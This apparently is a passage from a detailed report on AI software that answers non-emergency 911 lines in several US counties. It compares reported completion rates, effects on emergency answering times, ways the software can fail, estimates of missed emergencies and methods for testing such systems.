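| Non-emergency calls to staff | 206,118 | 191,839 | 74,540 |
| Calls to Ava | None | 10,960 | 87,553 |
| 911 calls answered within 20 seconds | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |

Staff took 61% fewer non-emergency calls in 2025 than in 2024, but Ava accounts for only part of the drop. Ava took about 77,000 more calls while staff took about 117,000 fewer, so the total fell by about 40,000. People who used to hang up and redial may now get through the first time, or the center may have changed how it counts calls.

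In SNO911's *Annual Report 2024* (2026), executive director Kurt Mills expected to automate 75% to 80% of non-emergency calls, but Ava took only 54% of them in 2025, if the two counts do not overlap. The number of those callers Ava then transferred to a person is unknown.

Mills also said that Ava had processed more than 200,000 calls since late 2024, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. The calls in the annual reports total only 98,513 by the end of 2025. Both numbers could be right if he was speaking well into 2026 and use had grown quickly. The center authorized 111 full-time dispatcher positions in both 2024 and 2025, so it does not seem to have cut positions when it adopted the software.

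In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker also named Ava handled more than 35,000 calls "within just months", according to CBS News' October report *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026). The center answers more than 670,000 calls a year, according to Lake County Emergency Communications, so 35,000 is about 5% of a year's calls. "Handled" could mean that the software finished the call or only that it picked up. It is unknown how many callers it passed to staff, whether emergency answering times changed or how many people complained.

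Arlington County, Virginia, uses a simpler system built on Amazon's cloud services. It asks callers why they are calling, compares the answer with stored phrases, and offers to text them a link to a web page on a topic such as towed cars or storm damage. Callers can opt out at several points and wait for a call-taker. Timothy Kane is the operations manager of Arlington's 911 center. His paper, *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* (public safety answering points, or 911 centers), reports 74,601 interactions with the system between May 28, 2024, and February 15, 2025. He treats these as calls the system diverted, but they may include callers who opted out.

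Kane's other figure is more informative. The center received 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, a drop of roughly 17% if the 2022 calls were spread evenly over the year. The county also hired a company to manage notices about cars towed from private property, which probably explains some of the drop.

Monterey County, California, is one of the few centers to publish how many calls its software completed. The county's 911 director stated in NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the system received 9,635 calls in April 2024 and resolved 2,920 of them, or 30%, without a call-taker. The other 6,715 callers presumably reached a person or hung up. The director put the cost at $1,000 a month or less, or at most about 34 cents for each call the software resolved that month.

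*AI-Driven Transformation in 9-1-1 Operations* (2025), from the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), reports later reductions in non-emergency calls of 36% on average in Monterey County and up to 40% at Jeffcom 911, which serves Jefferson County, Colorado. The agency drew on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, so these percentages probably come from the centers themselves.

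In Virginia Beach, Virginia, AI responds to more than 40% of non-emergency interactions and has saved dispatchers over 900 hours of talk time, according to Government Technology's *When Trouble Calls, Virginia Beach, Va., Lets AI Answer*. That is less than half of a full-time employee's annual hours, although calls also create work beyond talking.

#### New Orleans

New Orleans uses AI on 911 calls, but only to screen repeated reports of a car crash. The tool answers when every operator is busy and the caller is within 200 meters of a crash the center already knows about, according to *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) by the Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's 911 center.

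The tool asks whether the person is calling about that crash. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. If the caller says "yes", the tool tells them that the center knows about the crash and asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information. Otherwise, they can hang up.

OPCD has used the tool since fall 2023 and says its own compliance team has audited it heavily, but OPCD has not said how many calls the tool has screened or what the audits found. Its director, Karl Fasold, told NTIA in 2024 that the center's AI tools had improved answering times and reduced the need for overtime, but he gave no figures. His remark about overtime supports the concern that dispatchers elsewhere could lose extra pay.

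The New Orleans system is a poor comparison for Onondaga's. It asks one question about one kind of event and sends the caller to a human by default, while Onondaga's tool has to identify the caller's problem from an open conversation.

### Results that vendors have reported

Companies that sell the software generally report higher completion rates than centers do. In Grant County, Washington, Ava took 15,000 calls in two months and only 20% of the callers spoke to a person, according to Aurelian's *Refocusing on priorities by automating non-emergency calls*. Aurelian's case studies give rates of 67% for La Crosse County, Wisconsin, and 60% for Kalamazoo County, Michigan. Motorola Solutions reports a 71% "deflection rate" at the San Diego County Sheriff's office, where its system has run around the clock since February 2026.

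| Center | Period | Share of calls | What the share counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Monterey County | April 2024 | 30% | Resolved without a call-taker | Center |
| Snohomish County | 2025 | 54% | Taken by the software, including any it transferred | Center |
| Kalamazoo County | Unknown | 60% | "Automated" | Vendor |
| La Crosse County | First 70 days | 67% | "Resolved" | Vendor |
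| San Diego County Sheriff | Since late 2025 | 71% | "Deflected" | Vendor |
| Grant County | Two months | 80% | Caller never spoke to a person | Vendor |

Vendors have an obvious reason to publicize their best customers. The technology has also improved quickly, so Monterey's result from April 2024 probably understates what current systems can do. But a high completion rate doesn't necessarily mean callers were helped, because a center could easily count a call as a success when the caller gave up in frustration before speaking to a person.

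Complaint counts would help to separate the two, but these centers have not published any. Two favorable accounts come from people who are not neutral. Monterey's director said that residents and staff had received the system well, and Aurelian quotes a Grant County employee who had expected poor customer service but changed their mind.

People in New Orleans objected in August 2026 after a Shreveport Times headline claimed that the city would use AI to answer 911 calls "instead of a human". The newspaper later corrected the story, but national outlets had already run similar versions, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). Because people were reacting to a system the city does not have, the backlash is better evidence of public trust than of how the tool performs.

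### Whether emergency callers get a faster answer

Snohomish County is a good test of Onondaga officials' argument that the tool frees call-takers for emergencies. The number of non-emergency calls its staff handled fell by more than half in a year, but the result is disappointing. The share of 911 calls answered within 20 seconds rose by two percentage points in 2024, when Ava had barely started and emergency calls fell by 9%, but by only a tenth of a point in 2025, when Ava took most of its calls.

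Calls were answered faster in five months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024, and slower in the other seven. In July, the slowest month of both years, the figure fell from 96.9% to 96.3%. The center also moved into a new building in 2025, with 40 positions for call-takers and dispatchers instead of 30, which makes it harder to attribute the small gain to the software.

Snohomish was already answering about 98% of 911 calls within 20 seconds, so it had little room to improve. Onondaga has more room, since it was at 94.7% in 2024. The software may also have helped in ways this measure does not capture, such as giving call-takers a break or letting them stay longer with a frightened caller.

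Jeffcom's experience is another reason for caution. In an August 2024 statement published by NTIA, its deputy director credited AI with helping the center meet national standards. That month Jeffcom answered only 77.5% of 911 calls within 15 seconds, while the national standard is 90%, according to Jeffcom 911's *Jeffcom Monthly Report August 2024* (2024). Answering might have been even slower without the software, but a center can substantially cut its non-emergency calls and still miss its emergency target.

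The benefit is clearer for people with routine problems. In La Crosse County, dispatchers often had to put non-emergency callers on hold to take a 911 call, an official told Wisconsin Public Radio. Ava can deal with those callers immediately. SNO911 also promised residents an end to non-emergency hold times, at least for callers willing to stay with the software.

### How the software can fail

#### Emergencies on the wrong line

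The most serious risk is that the software treats an emergency as a routine call. According to KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, Ava flags a call in Kitsap County, Washington, as a possible emergency when the caller thinks they are following a drunk driver. The software then asks the caller to stay on the line for a dispatcher or hang up and dial 911.

Unlike that caller, some people will not or cannot name the problem plainly. TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quotes a commenter who wondered, after the New Orleans story, what AI would do with someone who has to be discreet and "order a 'pizza'". People sometimes pretend to order food so that an abuser in the room does not realize they are calling for help. An alert call-taker may catch on and ask yes-or-no questions. Software could be instructed to do the same, but if it relied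 on a list of emergency words it would probably miss the call, since the list is unlikely to include "pizza".

Ben Winters, who directs work on AI and privacy at the Consumer Federation of America, told Central Current that he would be "very worried" about missed emergencies if a bot sorted emergency calls. He did not describe an actual incident, and the published accounts of the centers above do not mention an emergency that the software missed. This is weak evidence that none were missed, because a center may never learn that a call it filed as a noise complaint was really an assault.

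Onondaga's spokesman, Justin Sayles, said other counties using Prepared raised no concerns. He did not say whether those counties use it to answer calls or only to transcribe them.

#### Distressed callers and other languages

Winters also said that AI transcription is more likely to miss words when a person is crying, rushed or on speakerphone. If the answering tool relies on a transcript, it could therefore miss a word that signals an emergency. Call-takers mishear people too, but they can hear that someone is crying even when they can't make out the words.

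As a safeguard, Snohomish County's call-answering software, Ava, transfers a caller to a dispatcher if it has difficulty understanding what the caller needs, or if the center reserves that kind of call for people, according to SNO911 (2024). The first rule does not help when the software gets a word wrong and continues with a plausible but incorrect interpretation of the problem, because it has not detected any difficulty.

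Vendors often advertise how many languages their systems speak. Ava speaks 35, according to KIRO 7. That number is weak evidence of how well a system understands each language, or English spoken with a strong accent. Aliya Bhatia, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Central Current that translation tools may have little native writing to learn from in some languages, so they may use outdated words that listeners do not understand, or even invent words. Bhatia was discussing translation, but the same shortage of examples could affect software that talks with callers directly.

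In Onondaga County, the most common languages among people with limited English include Ukrainian, Nepali and Burmese. Sayles said the technology would be able to translate all three. The county has not published accuracy results for any of them. Even so, imperfect translation may serve a caller better than a wait for an interpreter, particularly if the question is simple.

#### Hang-ups and outages

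Some people hang up as soon as they hear a machine. Aurelian itself said the biggest constraint in Grant County was callers' willingness to take part. Someone with an emergency who hangs up and then dials 911 loses a little time, but if the caller gives up, nobody may respond. A center could reduce this risk by having staff call back people who hang up early, but it is unknown whether Onondaga does so.

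The greeting on Arlington's system tells anyone with an emergency to hang up and dial 911. The message takes a few seconds and redirects callers who know they have an emergency, but it is less useful to someone who isn't sure whether a smell of gas counts as one.

An outage would send the software's calls back to the staff, or leave them unanswered if the center had not prepared. Snohomish's Ava took an average of 240 calls a day in 2025, while staff took 204 non-emergency calls a day. Losing the software for a day would have more than doubled the staff's non-emergency calls. An outage would be especially harmful during a storm, which can cut power and phone service while the number of calls rises. Arlington first used its system for calls about storm damage, sending people a link to report it online. Callers need a working mobile phone and an internet connection to use such a link.

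### How many emergencies could the software miss?

Suppose the software answers 200,000 calls a year, 1% of those calls are emergencies, and the software fails to recognize 2% of the emergencies. It would miss 40 of the 2,000 emergencies each year.

The figure of 200,000 matches county officials' estimate of Onondaga's non-emergency calls, though the tool probably answers fewer. The two percentages are invented for illustration. Doubling any of the three numbers doubles the number of missed emergencies. With 200,000 calls, the number of missed emergencies varies as follows.

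| Share of calls that are emergencies | Software misses 0.5% | Software misses 2% | Software misses 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% (200 emergencies) | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1% (2,000 emergencies) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 3% (6,000 emergencies) | 30 | 120 | 300 |

The number of missed emergencies depends just as much on how many calls the software answers. With the original percentages, it would miss about 20 emergencies a year if it answered all of Onondaga's ten-digit and information lines, and about two if it answered only the information line.

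The share of emergencies could be well above 1%. Aurelian says the fifth of Grant County callers who reached a person did so for matters such as domestic violence, sexual assault and crimes in progress. Many of those calls may not have needed an immediate response, but they suggest that a non-emergency line can receive many serious calls.

#### Compared with call-takers

Forty missed emergencies would be alarming only if call-takers would have missed fewer. If call-takers missed 1% of the same 2,000 emergencies, they would miss 20, and the software would miss 20 more than they did. If tired call-takers missed 3%, they would miss 60, and the software would miss 20 fewer. No miss rate is available for either Onondaga's staff or its software, so it is unknown whether the software increases or reduces missed emergencies.

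Call-takers and software may also make different kinds of mistakes. A tired call-taker at the end of a double shift might miss an emergency that the software would detect. But if the software misinterprets a Burmese phrase, for example, it will repeat the mistake with every caller who uses that phrase until someone notices.

#### Compared with callers left waiting

Without the software, callers sometimes face a long wait. Suppose that 5% of the 200,000 callers would have hung up before anyone answered, and that 1% of those who hung up had emergencies. Then 100 people with emergencies would not have reached anyone on that line. Even if half of them immediately dialed 911, the other 50 would outnumber the 40 emergencies that the software missed.

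The software has less of an advantage at a center that answers its non-emergency lines quickly. Nobody has published how many callers who hung up before Onondaga's staff answered had emergencies, or how many called back.

If the software let staff answer thousands of 911 calls a few seconds sooner, some patients, such as those in cardiac arrest, might benefit. But if it misses an emergency, help can arrive minutes or hours late, so a center cannot weigh the benefit against the harm just by counting calls.

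#### The cost of caution

A center can reduce missed emergencies by setting the software to transfer callers at any hint of danger. Salt Lake County, Utah, planned to do this with an AI system due to start on December 4, 2026. The county's 911 director said the system was "set very sensitive" to emergencies, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

This caution makes more work for staff. In the example, 198,000 callers do not have emergencies. Suppose the software transfers 10% of them to staff at its normal setting and misses 40 emergencies, while at a more sensitive setting it transfers 30% and misses 10. The more sensitive setting would then give staff 39,600 more routine calls a year and catch 30 more emergencies, or 1,320 calls for each one. At two minutes a call, that is 44 hours of work for each additional emergency caught.

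Many people would consider that worthwhile to save a life. But a center that adopted the software because it was short of staff would lose part of the benefit and may be tempted to lower the software's sensitivity. This is a good reason to judge such software on missed emergencies as well as the share of calls it completes.

### Standards and testing

The professional bodies for 911 centers have not settled how to evaluate this kind of software. APCO, the association that certifies the Onondaga center's training program, announced in October 2025 that it would write a standard on best practices for AI. In the fall of 2026, APCO's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications* still described the standard as being developed by a working group. The planned topics include training, cybersecurity, ethics and legal questions.

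The 2025 version of the joint quality assurance standard from APCO and the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), which covers how centers review their work, has expanded guidance on AI and automation, according to APCO International's *APCO Announces the Final Approval and Publication of Quality Assurance*. Federal guidance from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) calls on centers to evaluate AI for operability, security and resilience, but also presents voice assistants as a way to let staff focus on emergencies. NTIA lists the lack of national standards among the obstacles to using AI well.

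April Heinze, a NENA vice president, said that someone calling 911 with an emergency should hear a reassuring, competent and empathetic human voice, according to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*. Onondaga County meets that standard for people who dial 911, but not for those who report an emergency on a ten-digit line connected to the AI tool.

Without a finished standard, a center has to design its own tests. Fairfax County, Virginia, began a limited trial in August 2025 on calls that did not need police, fire or medical crews, and made any expansion depend on the results (Fairfax County, 2025). This is a sensible way to start, but a trial without emergencies cannot show how often the software misses them.

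Listening to a random sample of calls is not very effective either, because missed emergencies are rare. In the example, the software misses one emergency in every 5,000 calls. A reviewer who listened to 1,000 random calls would have an 82% chance of finding none, and might wrongly conclude that the software was safe. The reviewer would need to listen to about 15,000 calls to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

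Two other methods need much less listening. The center could have testers act out emergencies, including quiet ones and ones in Nepali or Burmese. With 500 such calls and a 2% miss rate, it should find about ten failures. If call-takers answered the same test calls, the center could compare its staff with the software directly. It could also look for people who spoke to the software and then dialed 911 within the hour, and review those recordings first.
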